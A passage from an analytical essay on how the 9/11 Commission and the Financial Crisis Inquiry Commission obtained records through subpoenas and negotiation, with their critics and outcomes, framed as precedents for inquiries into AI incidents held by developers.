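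Two senators then threatened to delay a highway funding bill unless the House considered the extension. The Los Angeles Times' *Speaker Will Yield on 9/11 Panel Report* reports that Hastert gave way on February 27, 2004, the day the Senate passed the extension. He said he could accept a report by July 26 because the original law already let the commission exist until then. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108-207* (2004) changed the report deadline from 18 months to 20 and cut the winding-up period from 60 days to 30. The new deadline fell on the opening day of the Democratic convention. Some lawmakers had wanted to delay the report until January, after the election.

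The two-month extension made a large difference. By mid-March 2004 the commission had held only ten of its 19 days of hearings. Its last hearing, on the air defense of the United States on the morning of the attacks, took place in June, three weeks after the original deadline.

### The three subpoenas

The commission issued no subpoenas in its first ten months. Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, had told federal agencies to cooperate, and the staff relied on written requests. Agencies complied unevenly, and in July 2003 Kean complained publicly that the CIA, the Pentagon and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were stonewalling.

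The commission issued its first subpoena to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. In May 2003 it had asked the FAA for all documents on the agency's tracking of the hijacked planes and its communications with the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the military command that defends the country's airspace. The FAA sent 40 boxes holding 150,000 pages in September, according to the agency's chronology, reproduced in *FAA History October 15, 2003* (Brown, 2013). The FAA told the commission that this was everything, but commission staff who interviewed FAA employees heard about tapes, statements and reports that were not in the boxes.

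On October 14 the commissioners voted to issue the subpoena. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, they said the delay had "undermined our confidence in the completeness of the FAA's production." Roemer called the agency's compliance "pitiful" in an interview for *9/11 panel issues first subpoena, to FAA* (Waterman, 2003). The FAA denied knowingly withholding anything and partly blamed the way it had searched its files. An inspector general later found no sign of intent and attributed the problem to misunderstandings between the agency and the commission's staff. That is probably right, but it means the agency left out some of the most important records while believing it had complied, and nobody outside would have known without the interviews.

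One of the records the staff heard about, a tape of air traffic controllers' accounts, no longer existed. In a May 2004 letter to McCain, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reconstructed what had happened to it. Shortly before noon on September 11, 2001, the manager of the air traffic control center for the New York area gathered at least six controllers who had handled or tracked two of the hijacked planes and recorded them describing what they had done. He wanted their accounts to be immediately available to law enforcement. To get the local union's agreement, he promised that the tape would be temporary.

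Three days later he and the center's quality assurance manager received an email telling them to keep all records from that day. It ended by telling them, if in doubt, to "RETAIN IT." The quality assurance manager decided that this did not apply to the tape, because the people who sent the email did not know the tape existed. Sometime between December 2001 and February 2002 he crushed the cassette in his hand, cut the tape into small pieces and dropped them into trash cans around the building. Nobody had listened to the tape or copied it. He had refused to let one of the controllers hear her own statement when she was preparing her written one.

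The inspector general did not accuse either manager of a cover-up. Five of the six controllers wrote statements, one of them three weeks after the attacks, and some had looked at radar data or radio transcripts first. Those statements may well be more accurate than the tape on technical points, but nobody can now compare the two. The order to preserve evidence was prompt and plainly worded, but it failed because the person holding the evidence also decided whether the order covered it.

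The commission issued its second subpoena, to the Defense Department, three weeks after the first. The 9/11 Commission's *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003), released on November 7, said the department had assured the commissioners several times that it had handed over all the records of NORAD and certain Air Force commands, but that the staff had then found important ones missing. It added that other parts of the department had cooperated well. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, promised to help. The same day, the Department of Defense's *DoD Support to the 911 Commission Announced* (2003) quoted Stephen Cambone, one of Rumsfeld's deputies, as saying that officials who expected to miss a deadline were to tell him or Rumsfeld.

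The third subpoena went to New York City. The commission wanted tapes and transcripts of emergency calls from the day of the attacks, as well as transcripts of several hundred fire department interviews with its own firefighters. More than four months after the first request, the city had not produced them. Title VI's duty to supply information did not cover the city, so a subpoena was the commission's only form of legal pressure. The commissioners voted for one on November 19. The next day, another *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003) explained that they could not wait any longer because their deadline was approaching. The two sides reached a deal in December.

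The commission settled all three disputes without going to court and reported that it had received the access it needed. Kean and Hamilton have since argued that the threat of a subpoena alone is a powerful incentive, according to the survey introduced by Wright. Their own experience supports a weaker claim, because the FAA, the Pentagon and the city all knew from the start that the commission had subpoena power, yet their production was still incomplete until the commissioners voted to use it. It also helped that none of the three was willing to go to court, since the report was due in about six months and litigation might have outlasted the commission.

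### The air defense timeline

The subpoenas to the FAA and the Pentagon led to the commission's most striking correction of the official record. According to the commission's *Staff Statement 17*, four fighters were on alert to defend the northeastern United States on the morning of the attacks, two at Otis in Massachusetts and two at Langley in Virginia. They answered to the Northeast Air Defense Sector, NORAD's regional headquarters in Rome, New York. In May 2003, military and FAA officials gave the commission their accounts of when the sector had learned of each hijacking and how it had responded. The two agencies' accounts did not entirely agree, which was one reason the staff wanted the underlying records.

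Those records included recordings from the sector's operations floor and logs its staff kept at the time. The records contradicted the testimony on four points.

| Question | What officials said | What the recordings and logs established |
|---|---|---|
| When did the military learn that hijackers had taken American 77, which hit the Pentagon at 9:37? | At 9:24 | At 9:34 the FAA mentioned that the plane was missing; it never reported a hijacking |
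| When did the military learn about United 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03? | At 9:16 | At 10:07, after the crash; the hijacking itself had begun only at 9:28 |
| Why did the Langley fighters take off? | To meet American 77 or United 93 | To intercept American 11, which had already hit the World Trade Center |
| Could the military have stopped United 93 from reaching Washington? | Yes, it was following the plane and ready to intercept it | The military did not know about the plane, and NORAD had no authority to shoot until 10:31 |

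The Langley fighters had taken off because of a mistaken report that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. The plane had hit the North Tower at 8:46. On the recording, at about 9:21, the officer running the operations floor gives his superiors this report, and seconds later he orders the fighters to launch. Officials left the error out of their testimony, although it appeared in several logs and the people who had been on duty readily confirmed it.

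The false version made the military look worse in some ways than the true one. It implied that the air defenders had known about United 93 for 47 minutes, which made their failure to reach it hard to explain. They actually had nine minutes' warning of the first hijacking and none of the other three, so they could have done very little. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the Defense Department told the commission in March 2004 that its own testimony had been wrong. The staff presented the corrected timeline in June at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), where witnesses included the head of NORAD and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

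*Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* (Zinser, 2006) traced the error about American 77 to an FAA executive who was compiling a chronology in the week after the attacks. He took a 9:24 log entry about a hijacked American Airlines plane to mean American 77, without checking the tail number in the entry, which belonged to American 11. Other FAA officials copied the time from his chronology onto the agency's website in 2002 and into its answer to the commission in 2003. By then the time seemed well supported, because the military's testimony also contained it.

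It is less clear whether anyone lied. John Farmer, who led the staff's work on this subject, later wrote that the official version was "almost entirely and inexplicably, untrue," as quoted in oredigger61's *9-11*. An email from September 16, 2001 indicates that somebody at the sector had already searched the logs and tapes for the United 93 notification, yet the 2003 testimony repeated the false time of 9:16. After that testimony, the officer who commanded the sector on 9/11 wrote to a retired colleague that the Langley fighters had launched because of United 93, which was also wrong. He added that it was easiest to describe the launch as a response to American 77, because it would take a long time to explain to the public why fighters were sent against a plane flying away from its possible target.

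The commissioners considered asking the Justice Department to investigate possible false statements, according to JURIST's *9/11 panel weighed asking DOJ to probe false official testimony on plane tracking* (2006). Instead, a month before the commission closed, its staff referred the question to the inspectors general of the Transportation and Defense departments. Two years later, both reported that they had found no deliberate falsehood. Zinser, reporting for Transportation, did not accept the FAA officials' explanation for omitting the correct time for United 93, but he could not establish another motive. He noted that the same officials had openly recorded another notification that came too late. He also found that three FAA executives had learned of a separate error in the agency's answer to the commission but never corrected it. The Pentagon's inspector general, quoted in beSpacific's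 *DOD IG Review of Inaccurate 9/11 Related Testimony by FAA and DOD*, attributed the inaccurate testimony to the department's poor ability to reconstruct events.

If the inspectors general were right, the FAA officials who repeated the 9:24 time believed it, which strengthens the case for obtaining original records. Questioning may expose a lie, but it is less likely to expose a mistake that the witness believes. An AI developer summarizing millions of lines of its own logs could make the same sort of mistake in good faith, and outsiders could find it only by reading the logs.

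### The President's Daily Briefs

The commission did not get the same kind of access to the White House. It asked for several years of articles from the President's Daily Brief, a short, highly classified intelligence digest that the CIA at the time prepared for the president each morning. The request covered both the Clinton and Bush presidencies and included the August 6, 2001 article on al-Qaeda that had caused an uproar in 2002. The White House resisted, arguing, as Bush had in Berlin, that information given to a president needs protection. In October 2003 Kean threatened to subpoena the White House (Shenon, 2003, *Administration Faces Subpoenas From 9/11 Panel*).

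The commission and the White House reached an agreement in November. Kean, Hamilton, Gorelick and Zelikow would read a core group of articles that were clearly relevant to the investigation. Gorelick and Zelikow alone would read the whole set of several hundred and could add others to the core group if the White House agreed. All notes had to stay at the White House. The four would write a summary for the other commissioners, but the White House could review it first. The commission reserved the right to take further action if the arrangement did not give it what it needed.

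Some commissioners were dissatisfied with how the arrangement worked and proposed a subpoena in February 2004. The commission voted it down and accepted the limited access it had negotiated, according to UPI (2004). All the commissioners then received the full text of the August 6 item and a briefing of more than three hours on the team's 7,000-word report.

Each side had reasons to settle. A subpoena needed the support of commissioners from both parties, and Bush could have delayed the matter in court until after the deadline by claiming executive privilege, a president's constitutional right to keep some communications confidential. But claiming privilege over documents about the attacks would have been awkward for him in an election year, and as of the following month he had not claimed it for any document. The commission got much more than the White House had first been willing to give.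 Still, seven of its ten members had to judge most of this evidence from a summary that colleagues had written and the office under investigation had reviewed before they saw it.

### Bush, Cheney and Rice

The commission could not realistically force a sitting president to testify. Bush offered to meet only Kean and Hamilton, for one hour, according to CBS News. Vice President Dick Cheney also wanted to meet only the two leaders. The other commissioners objected. Former president Bill Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, had agreed to meet privately with the whole commission. Kean and Hamilton publicly thanked them on the same day they asked Bush and Cheney to reconsider.

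Bush and Cheney eventually met the full commission together in the Oval Office for three hours and ten minutes. Neither was under oath, and there was no official transcript because the White House treated the session as a private meeting. Clinton and Gore had each met the commission separately. A joint interview is a poor way to test two people's memories of the same events, since each hears the other's answers.

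Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had already spoken to the commission in private but refused to appear at a public hearing. A spokesman said she was following legal precedent, not her own preference, because White House staff did not testify before legislative bodies. Title VI had placed the commission in the legislative branch. Kean and Hamilton said they were disappointed and that the country would benefit from hearing her. They issued no subpoena, but the White House gave way, and she testified in public and under oath on April 8, 2004. The commission's main leverage over all three officials was its ability to tell the public who was refusing.

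### The detainees and the destroyed recordings

Some of the people who knew most about the plot were CIA prisoners held at secret locations. The commission needed what they had said about al-Qaeda and the planning of the attacks, but it was not investigating their treatment and never met any of them. According to an analysis discussed on Democracy Now!, about a quarter of the footnotes in the commission's report relied in some way on reports of interrogations.

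The fullest account of the commission's efforts is *Interrogations and Recordings* (Zelikow, 2007), a memo written after news of the recordings came out. According to the memo, the commission first asked in June 2003 for "all TDs and other reports of intelligence information obtained from interrogations" of 40 named people, and later added 78 more. TDs were the finished reports that the CIA circulated to other agencies. The list included Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, two senior al-Qaeda figures. The commission also required the CIA to identify anything it was withholding, in enough detail for the commission to challenge the decision.

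The CIA supplied many reports, but they were less detailed than the staff had expected. In September CIA officials explained that interrogators sent cables to headquarters, where other officers used them to write the reports. They assured the staff that nothing of substance was lost. In October the commission sent dozens of specific questions, asking how good the translation was, how interrogators had dealt with contradictions, exactly what question had produced a given answer, and how the detainee had behaved while giving it. The CIA responded with additional finished reports and general summaries.

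The commission concluded that the CIA had nothing more to give and that it would have to question the detainees itself, so it asked to see seven of them. At a lunch on December 23, 2003, George Tenet, the CIA's director, refused Kean and Hamilton, arguing that access might disrupt the interrogations. In January the commissioners told their staff to draft a letter that would make the dispute public. They also offered compromises, such as watching through one-way glass while somebody else asked the questions. The administration would agree only to put written questions to the detainees and pass back the answers. The commission accepted and got some useful statements, but it could not judge how far to believe them. A box on page 146 of its report warned readers about this.

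In 2002 the CIA videotaped some interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and al-Nashiri, and in 2005 it destroyed the tapes. The press learned of this in December 2007, and Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, confirmed it in *Director's Statement on the Taping of Early Detainee Interrogations* (Hayden, 2007). He wrote that the tapes had served as an internal check on a new program and that the written record had proved complete without them. He said that leaked tapes could have exposed CIA officers to retaliation, and that the agency had destroyed them only after deciding that they were not relevant to any inquiry.

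Kean and Hamilton reviewed their files and concluded that they had repeatedly asked for the kind of information the tapes would have contained. At the December lunch, Hamilton had also told Tenet that the CIA should hand over relevant documents even if the commission had not specifically requested them. Tenet mentioned several documents but no recordings. In *CIA stonewalling efforts to examine 9/11*, Kean and Hamilton (2008) wrote that officials had decided not to inform a lawful inquiry into one of the country's greatest tragedies, and they called this "obstruction."

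CIA spokesman Mark Mansfield called the charge "utterly without foundation," according to CBS News' *CIA: We Did Cooperate With 9/11 Commission*, and said the agency's help had made the commission's account of the plot possible. He suggested that the commission should have asked for videotapes if it wanted them. He said the agency had kept the tapes while the commission was active because "it was thought the commission could ask about tapes at some point."

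On the narrowest reading, the CIA has a point, since the first request was for reports and a videotape is not a report. But a recording could have answered the October questions about translation and demeanor better than any document, and the commission could hardly request by name tapes it did not know existed. Mansfield's explanation also makes the agency's position worse in one respect, because it means somebody at the CIA had realized the commission might want the tapes. Hayden wrote that the CIA's own inspector general had examined them in 2003, the year the commission was asking its questions, so they had not been forgotten.

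Federal law punishes people who knowingly conceal important facts from an official investigation. Zelikow wrote that he lacked the information to say whether anyone had done so, and that others should look into it. The Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the destruction of the tapes that same month. That investigation grew into its *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), which the committee, like the Commission, had to produce without the tapes. The study runs to more than 6,700 pages, most of them still classified at its release.

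## How the 9/11 Commission reached a unanimous report, and its critics

Kean and Hamilton, the commission's two chairmen, have said that they were "set up to fail." The Kirkus review of their memoir, *Without Precedent* (2006), lists their reasons: too broad a mandate, too tight a deadline and too small a budget. Kean also gave a political reason, that party leaders had chosen five people from each side to study a controversial subject and report in the middle of a presidential campaign. Yet all ten commissioners signed the 567-page report, released on July 22, 2004, and none dissented from any part of it.

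Luck played some part in the commission's unanimity, but much of it came from decisions Kean and Hamilton made early, before the staff had established many facts to argue over.

### One staff and two chairmen

Congressional committees usually have separate Republican and Democratic staffs, which prepare rival questions and sometimes rival reports. Kean and Hamilton insisted on a single nonpartisan staff, so no commissioner had party researchers to supply a competing account. Miller's *The Hurdles of Inquiry* counts this among their most consequential decisions.

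Kean and Hamilton also shared decisions and publicity. In Wilson Center's *9/11 Twenty Years Later*, Hamilton recalls expecting Kean to behave like a majority leader in Congress, who decides first and tells the minority afterward, but Kean told him he would not decide anything alone. They refused to appear on a television program unless it invited them both, and they encouraged their colleagues to go on air in pairs, one from each party. The commissioners also had dinner at one another's homes. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How the D's and R's faded in 9/11 commissioners' task*, the chairmen wrote that this had seemed trivial but helped, and that no vote split along party lines.

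### Narrative before judgment

Ernest May, a Harvard historian, was the commission's senior adviser and helped write the report. He described the work in *When Government Writes History*, a 2005 memoir in The New Republic. In January 2003 his friend Philip Zelikow called to say that Hamilton had approached him about running the staff. The two historians thought the commission's prospects were poor, but they saw a chance to write a full history of the attacks, covering al-Qaeda as well as the US government. The three official investigations of Pearl Harbor had concentrated on which Americans to blame and left scholars to reconstruct the Japanese side of the story years later.

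Kean, a former schoolteacher, already had much the same idea. Hamilton cared more about the recommendations, but he saw a tactical advantage in writing a history. Starting with a debate about what had happened would at least delay a partisan split among the commissioners over whose fault it was.

By mid-March 2003, May and Zelikow had outlined sixteen chapters, with headings and subheadings. They showed the outline only to the chairmen and two senior staff members, because they feared that an early argument about the report's structure would turn partisan. The other commissioners saw it in late spring and endorsed it almost without debate.

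The staff then had to agree on wording in public, one piece at a time. They wrote seventeen interim reports, according to The New York Review of Books, and read them aloud at the hearings. May remembers the staff working on these reports through entire nights, and the final report borrowed some of their language. Anyone who thought the staff had a fact wrong could object months before the final text was due. The interim reports also had to pass a review for classified information, which got the White House and the CIA used to seeing such material published.

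Teams of specialists wrote the first drafts of the final report, and everyone on the staff with the right clearance read them. Zelikow, May and two colleagues revised the text, sometimes together at a screen. They cut interpretive language, including adjectives and adverbs, so that readers would feel they were getting only the facts. All ten commissioners had to accept everything in the final version, so each in effect had a veto over every sentence. Several commissioners were also good editors. Tim Roemer, a Democrat, proposed opening with the morning of the attacks instead of the rise of al-Qaeda, and Fred Fielding, a Republican, seconded him. Bob Kerrey, a former Democratic senator who had taken Max Cleland's seat on the commission, wrote most of the preface.

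In the preface to its report, the 9/11 Commission said its aim "has not been to assign individual blame." It was more careful in the statement released with the report, writing that no single individual was responsible for the failure, but that individuals and institutions were "not absolved of responsibility." The commissioners declined to rank officials by fault, and so avoided the question most likely to divide them.

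The report's drafters were also lucky in their subject. The plot had developed mostly under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, and the hijackers carried it out under George W. Bush, a Republican. May explains that the drafters could therefore balance any point against one administration with a point against the other. If the whole story had fallen within one presidency, even a bare chronology would have favored one party, and the same methods might well have failed.

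### A bestseller and a law

Zelikow expected the government's printer to produce something expensive and hard to find, so the commission signed with a commercial publisher, W.W. Norton. Norton agreed to charge no more than ten dollars and to have copies in most American bookstores on the day of release. It printed 600,000 copies overnight and another half million within a week. Over the next eight months, people bought about two million copies of the various editions and downloaded the report 6.9 million times. The report was a finalist for the National Book Award.

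The timing that had worried House Speaker Dennis Hastert now helped the commission. The report came out four days before the Democratic convention, and neither party wanted to look indifferent to it. Allison's *The 9/11 Unstated Indictment* (2004) recounts that James Thompson, a Republican commissioner, warned leaders of his own party that voters would "fix political responsibility for failure" if something happened while the recommendations sat unused. According to FindLaw's *A Closer Look at the 9/11 Commission Report*, House Republican leaders moved up their plans after the Senate decided to act quickly, and Bush told his chief of staff to work out what he could do by executive order.

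On August 27 Bush created a National Counterterrorism Center by executive order. In December Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which wrote the center into law and created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. Until then the head of the CIA was expected to run his own agency, manage all the others and advise the president, which the commissioners thought was too much for one person.

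### What the government did not adopt

The commission closed on August 21, 2004, a month after it reported, and lost its staff, budget and legal powers. The commissioners then formed a private nonprofit, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for the remaining recommendations. The project could not subpoena witnesses or documents, but its ten members were well known, came from both parties and still agreed with one another, and reporters still wanted to talk to them. Kean and others toured the country arguing that the government was ignoring some of the recommendations. In December 2005 the project published a report card on the government's progress, with more Fs than As, and then shut down.

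The Commission made 41 recommendations. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks, traced what happened to those on intelligence and a few on border security.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Create a National Counterterrorism Center | Adopted in 2004, but the center may not direct the execution of operations |
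| Put one director over all the intelligence agencies | Adopted in 2004, but with weak control over the agencies' budgets |
| Publish the total intelligence budget | Adopted by law in 2007 |
| Keep domestic intelligence in the FBI | Adopted; Congress never created a separate agency |
| Check travelers' biometrics, such as fingerprints or faces, on entry and exit | Complete for people arriving by air or sea; still incomplete for departures in 2026 |
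| Move the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Defense Department | Not adopted |
| Reform congressional oversight of intelligence | Partly adopted, without either of the main options |

The paramilitary proposal failed because neither the Defense Department nor the CIA wanted it. In 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and CIA Director Porter Goss jointly wrote that they saw no need for a change.

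Reform of congressional oversight is the best-known failure. The commissioners had called Congress's supervision of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested that Congress either merge the House and Senate intelligence committees into one or let each chamber's committee both authorize programs and fund them. Congress gives those two tasks to separate committees, so an agency that dislikes what the intelligence committee wants can hope for a better result from the committee that funds it.

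Congress did neither. The Senate abolished the eight-year term limit on its intelligence committee in October 2004 so that members could build up experience. It also provided for a subcommittee on intelligence spending but has never set it up. The House created a panel in 2007 to bring the two kinds of committee together and disbanded it four years later. The commissioners had warned that few things are harder to change than committee jurisdictions. In *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* (Roll Call, 2005), Kristen Breitweiser, one of the New Jersey widows, said that Congress would not reform itself unless families went to the Capitol to "raise havoc." The Homeland Security Project's *Reflections on the Tenth Anniversary of The 9/11 Commission Report* still listed the subject.

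In its 2026 review, the House Intelligence Committee, which would gain power from the change, agreed that Congress should bring the two functions closer together. The committees that control the money would lose power, and they have so far been able to prevent it. A commission that reports to Congress has little leverage when it recommends that some members of Congress give up power.

### Zelikow's ties to the White House

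Critics objected most often to the choice of Zelikow as executive director. He had worked with Condoleezza Rice on the National Security Council staff in an earlier administration, and they had written a book together. Holland adds in *An Old Schism Haunts the 9/11 Commission* that Zelikow served on her transition team in 2000 and 2001 and played an important part in demoting Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief. After the attacks, Zelikow helped draft the administration's 2002 national security strategy. He was therefore investigating a close colleague and a demotion he had helped bring about.

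Philip Shenon, who covered the commission for The New York Times and wrote a book about it, told Goodman in *Interview with Philip Shenon* that Zelikow influenced the final report more than several of the commissioners did. He said many staff members felt that their most controversial conclusions, especially about accountability in the Bush administration, were left out. Some also wondered whether the outcome was settled in advance, since the outline existed before they started work. Zelikow hurt his own case three weeks before the 2004 election, when he told an audience at Harvard that the report did not contradict what the administration had said about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, according to The Harvard Crimson's *9/11 Report in Line With Bush* (2004).

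FAS's *Inside the 9/11 Commission* reports that former commissioners and staff immediately disputed the book's account of Zelikow. They had some good arguments. Hamilton, the senior Democrat, had first approached him. May, whom the Senate had once confirmed unanimously as the nonpartisan member of another commission, edited the report with him. Zelikow told a reporter, in an article reproduced by History News Network, that he was only an "author surrogate." Five Democrats also had to approve every line.

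These safeguards were better at stopping Zelikow from putting something into the report than from leaving something out. A commissioner can strike a slanted sentence, but he may never learn of a finding that a staff member wrote and the front office cut. Even if Zelikow was scrupulously fair, as many of his colleagues believe, the commission had no way to prove it to people who doubted him. Shenon sensibly suggests that later inquiries choose a director with fewer conflicts and guarantee the staff access to the commissioners.

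### Posner's critique

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made the most searching case against the commission in his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). He admired the report's narrative but thought it did not support the recommendations. According to *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (Petersen, 2017), Posner argued that the narrative describes people who managed badly, by failing to pass on names or follow up leads, and that the sensible response to bad management is to replace the managers. He objected that the commissioners instead proposed a new structure, and that Congress, with an election near, adopted it without careful thought.

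Posner also thought the commissioners had overvalued unanimity. He argued that the panel was bipartisan but not nonpartisan, and that the members' questions at the hearings showed they were all still mindful of their party. They could agree only on a text that seemed to blame Clinton and Bush equally, so readers could not tell whether the evidence supported equal blame or the members had settled on it to reach agreement. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, quotes his forecast that the reorganization was "more likely to be a recipe for bureaucratic infighting" than an improvement.

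Falkenrath (2004), a former deputy homeland security adviser in Bush's White House, reached a similar view in *The 9/11 Commission Report*. He expected the Commission's first nine chapters to become a basic text for students, but he did not think its recommendations followed from them. He also complained that the commissioners neither identified the responsible officials nor explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks.

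The 9/11 Commission had anticipated part of this criticism in its chapter on reorganizing the government: "Good people can overcome bad structures. They should not have to." That reply has some merit, because the agencies failed to share information under two presidents, which suggests that a few poor managers were not the whole problem. But George Tenet ran the CIA under both, so comparing the two administrations does not fully separate the effects of structure from those of management.

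Posner's forecast has proved fairly accurate. The House Intelligence Committee found in 2026 that nearly every administration had seen tension between the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA over who actually advises the president. The director's office, planned as a staff of several hundred, had grown far larger. The committee still thought Congress was right to create the post. It also thought agencies share intelligence much better than they did in 2001, partly because of better technology.

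May conceded that the unanimous report was "probably too balanced." Some staff members came from the agencies under investigation and expected to return to them, and the drafts came to include praise, not all of it deserved, to offset criticism. The report treated the two presidents even more gently. According to May, it conceals how little authority Clinton had over his own military and intelligence agencies, and it hides in a footnote evidence that Bush wanted stronger action against al-Qaeda before his advisers did.

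In other places the drafters set contradictory claims side by side and left readers to choose. They wrote that public skepticism about Clinton's 1998 missile strikes on al-Qaeda probably affected later decisions about using force, then reported in the next sentence that his national security adviser felt no constraint. The critic Benjamin DeMott objected to this habit in First of the Month's *Whitewash as Public Service*, arguing that it reduced questions of responsibility to mere differences of opinion. Kean and Hamilton replied to such charges that nobody could trace the attacks directly to one official's mistake, and that the report named those in charge. Both points are true, but readers cannot learn from the report which officials performed worse than others.

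### In what sense the report is authoritative

People who call the report authoritative may mean that it is accurate, that the public accepts it, or that the government acted on it.

The commission's report is largely accurate. Petersen, who spent more than 35 years in intelligence, remembers sitting at CIA headquarters during the hearings and thinking that much of what he heard was "just off." But he came to regard the finished report as generally solid, and his view carries more weight because the report criticized his agency so heavily. The commission's correction of the air defense timeline is probably its best detective work.

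The account is weaker on al-Qaeda's motives, because the commissioners thought American foreign policy too controversial to discuss except in recommendations for the future. It is also weaker on details of the plot that came only from detainees the commission could not question. It has at least one serious omission as well. Tenet told the commission in January 2004 that he had given Rice a specific warning at a meeting in July 2001, but the report does not mention this. Kean and Hamilton later said that nobody had told them about the meeting, but a transcript then showed that Tenet had described it in an interview attended by commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste.

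Many of the families' remaining questions concern Saudi Arabia. The commissioners found no evidence that the Saudi government, or any senior Saudi official personally, had funded al-Qaeda. Shenon says that some of the staff thought the report underplayed the evidence of possible Saudi ties to the plot. In 2024 a federal court unsealed a 1999 video in which Omar al-Bayoumi, a Saudi whom the FBI linked to two of the hijackers, points out landmarks in Washington. Brett Eagleson, who leads a group of victims' relatives, said the commission never saw the video and that his group considered the report void. That goes too far, since the video does not show who funded al-Qaeda, but the commissioners did reach their conclusion without evidence they would have wanted. They had warned in the preface that new information would come to light.

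Public acceptance is harder to measure, because sales figures show how many people wanted the report, not how many believed it. *A Failure of Imagination* describes how the commissioners worked to head off conspiracy theories, but the self-described 9/11 truth movement rejected their account and wrote its own. Among politicians, journalists and teachers, though, no rival version has displaced the commission's account. Unanimity is a large part of the reason. The survey that Wright introduced contrasts the 9/11 report with the report on the financial crisis, which that inquiry's commissioners adopted on a party-line vote and which had far less influence.

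The government acted on the report to an unusual degree. *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, by Tama, credits commissions with spurring the largest overhaul of government and intelligence since 1947. Tama thinks commissions are most useful in a crisis, when politicians feel they must act but cannot agree on what to do. The House Intelligence Committee believes the reforms helped prevent another attack on the same scale, but admits that luck, alert citizens and foreign police forces also helped. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Congress adopted the proposals quickly, which is good evidence of the commission's political strength in the autumn of 2004 but little evidence that the proposals were right.

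## Two inquiries into private companies: the financial crisis and the Deepwater Horizon spill, 2009–2011

The 9/11 Commission got most of its evidence from government agencies. Two inquiries that began in 2009 and 2010 had to get theirs largely from private companies, some of which were also facing lawsuits or criminal investigations. They are therefore the closest precedents for an AI incident in which the developer holds most of the records. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could issue subpoenas, but its members split along party lines. None of the members of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill dissented, although it never got subpoena power. It reached one of its central findings by having a laboratory mix and test cement.

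### Six Democrats and four Republicans

Congress created the financial crisis commission in section 5 of the *Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009*, which President Barack Obama signed on May 20, 2009. According to Hennessey's *FCIC enabling statute*, the commission's job was to examine "the causes, domestic and global," of the crisis. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, both Democrats, appointed three members each, and Republican leaders appointed the other four. The Democrats chose Phil Angelides, a former California treasurer, as chairman, and the Republicans chose Bill Thomas, a former California congressman, as vice chairman.

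The chairman and vice chairman could issue a subpoena together. Otherwise, a subpoena needed a majority of the commission that included at least one Republican appointee, according to the survey that Wright introduced. Truthout's *Vowing Not to Be 'Chumps,' Financial Inquiry Subpoenas Goldman's Records* put the threshold at seven votes. That was true if all six Democrats voted together, but five Democrats and one Republican would also have been a majority. The final report needed only six votes from any members, so the Democrats could approve it without the Republican support they needed for a subpoena.

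The statute also listed 22 specific topics, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *History of the Commission*. The commission had about 50 staff and $9.8 million, two-thirds of the money the 9/11 Commission eventually received. It heard its first witness in January 2010, and its report was due on December 15 of that year. It still interviewed more than 700 people and held 19 days of hearings, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

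### Too few documents, then too many

By June 2010 the commission had issued 12 subpoenas. *Shaming Goldman* (Barr, 2010) reported that Thomas called most of them "friendly". The witnesses were willing to talk but needed a legal order to release them from confidentiality agreements they had signed. Subpoenas could be useful in an AI inquiry too, since developers' employees often work under similar agreements.

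The commission subpoenaed only two companies for failing to produce what it had asked for. One was Moody's, a credit rating agency, which judges how likely borrowers are to repay. The commission requested documents and emails from Moody's on March 10, 2010. Angelides told HuffPost that investigators concluded Moody's did not plan to comply, and that the commission issued the subpoena the same day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) announced the subpoena on April 21. Angelides said Moody's started producing documents only after that.

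The investment bank Goldman Sachs caused the opposite problem. Its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, promised voluntary cooperation when he testified in January, and Goldman then began delivering five terabytes of data, which the commission equated to 2.5 billion pages (Ellis, 2010, *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel*). The page figure is a rough measure based on about two kilobytes a page, not a count of documents. Even so, it amounts to 50 million pages for each member of the commission's staff, and is a thousand times the number the 9/11 Commission went through.

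Goldman supplied no index and identified some customers only by number. Thomas said some of the requested information was missing. Angelides complained that the commission had not asked for a dump truck of rubbish and should not have to play "Where's Waldo?" on behalf of the American people. He accused Goldman of trying to stall until the commission ran out of time.

Goldman said it was committed to providing the information and blamed human error for its incomplete answers. That is possible, but at least six other investment banks had answered the commission's specific requests. Goldman also had reasons to be careful about what it disclosed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had sued it for civil fraud in April over a mortgage deal, and federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were considering criminal investigations.

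On June 7, the commission announced that it had subpoenaed Goldman, partly to make the data usable. According to Truthout, the commission sought the customers' names and interviews with ten current and former executives. It also asked for a log of the documents Goldman had already given to a Senate subcommittee, which would have shown the staff what other investigators had requested. Goldman soon offered to schedule interviews. Thomas said the commission had made the subpoena public hoping that damage to the firm's reputation would improve its behavior.

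Subpoena power works better against a company that hands over too few documents than against one that hands over too many. A commission can prove that a document is missing, but it is harder to show that a company has hidden one among the others, especially before the commission's deadline. An AI developer with millions of agent transcripts could cause the same problem unintentionally by sending everything it had.

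### Three explanations of one crisis

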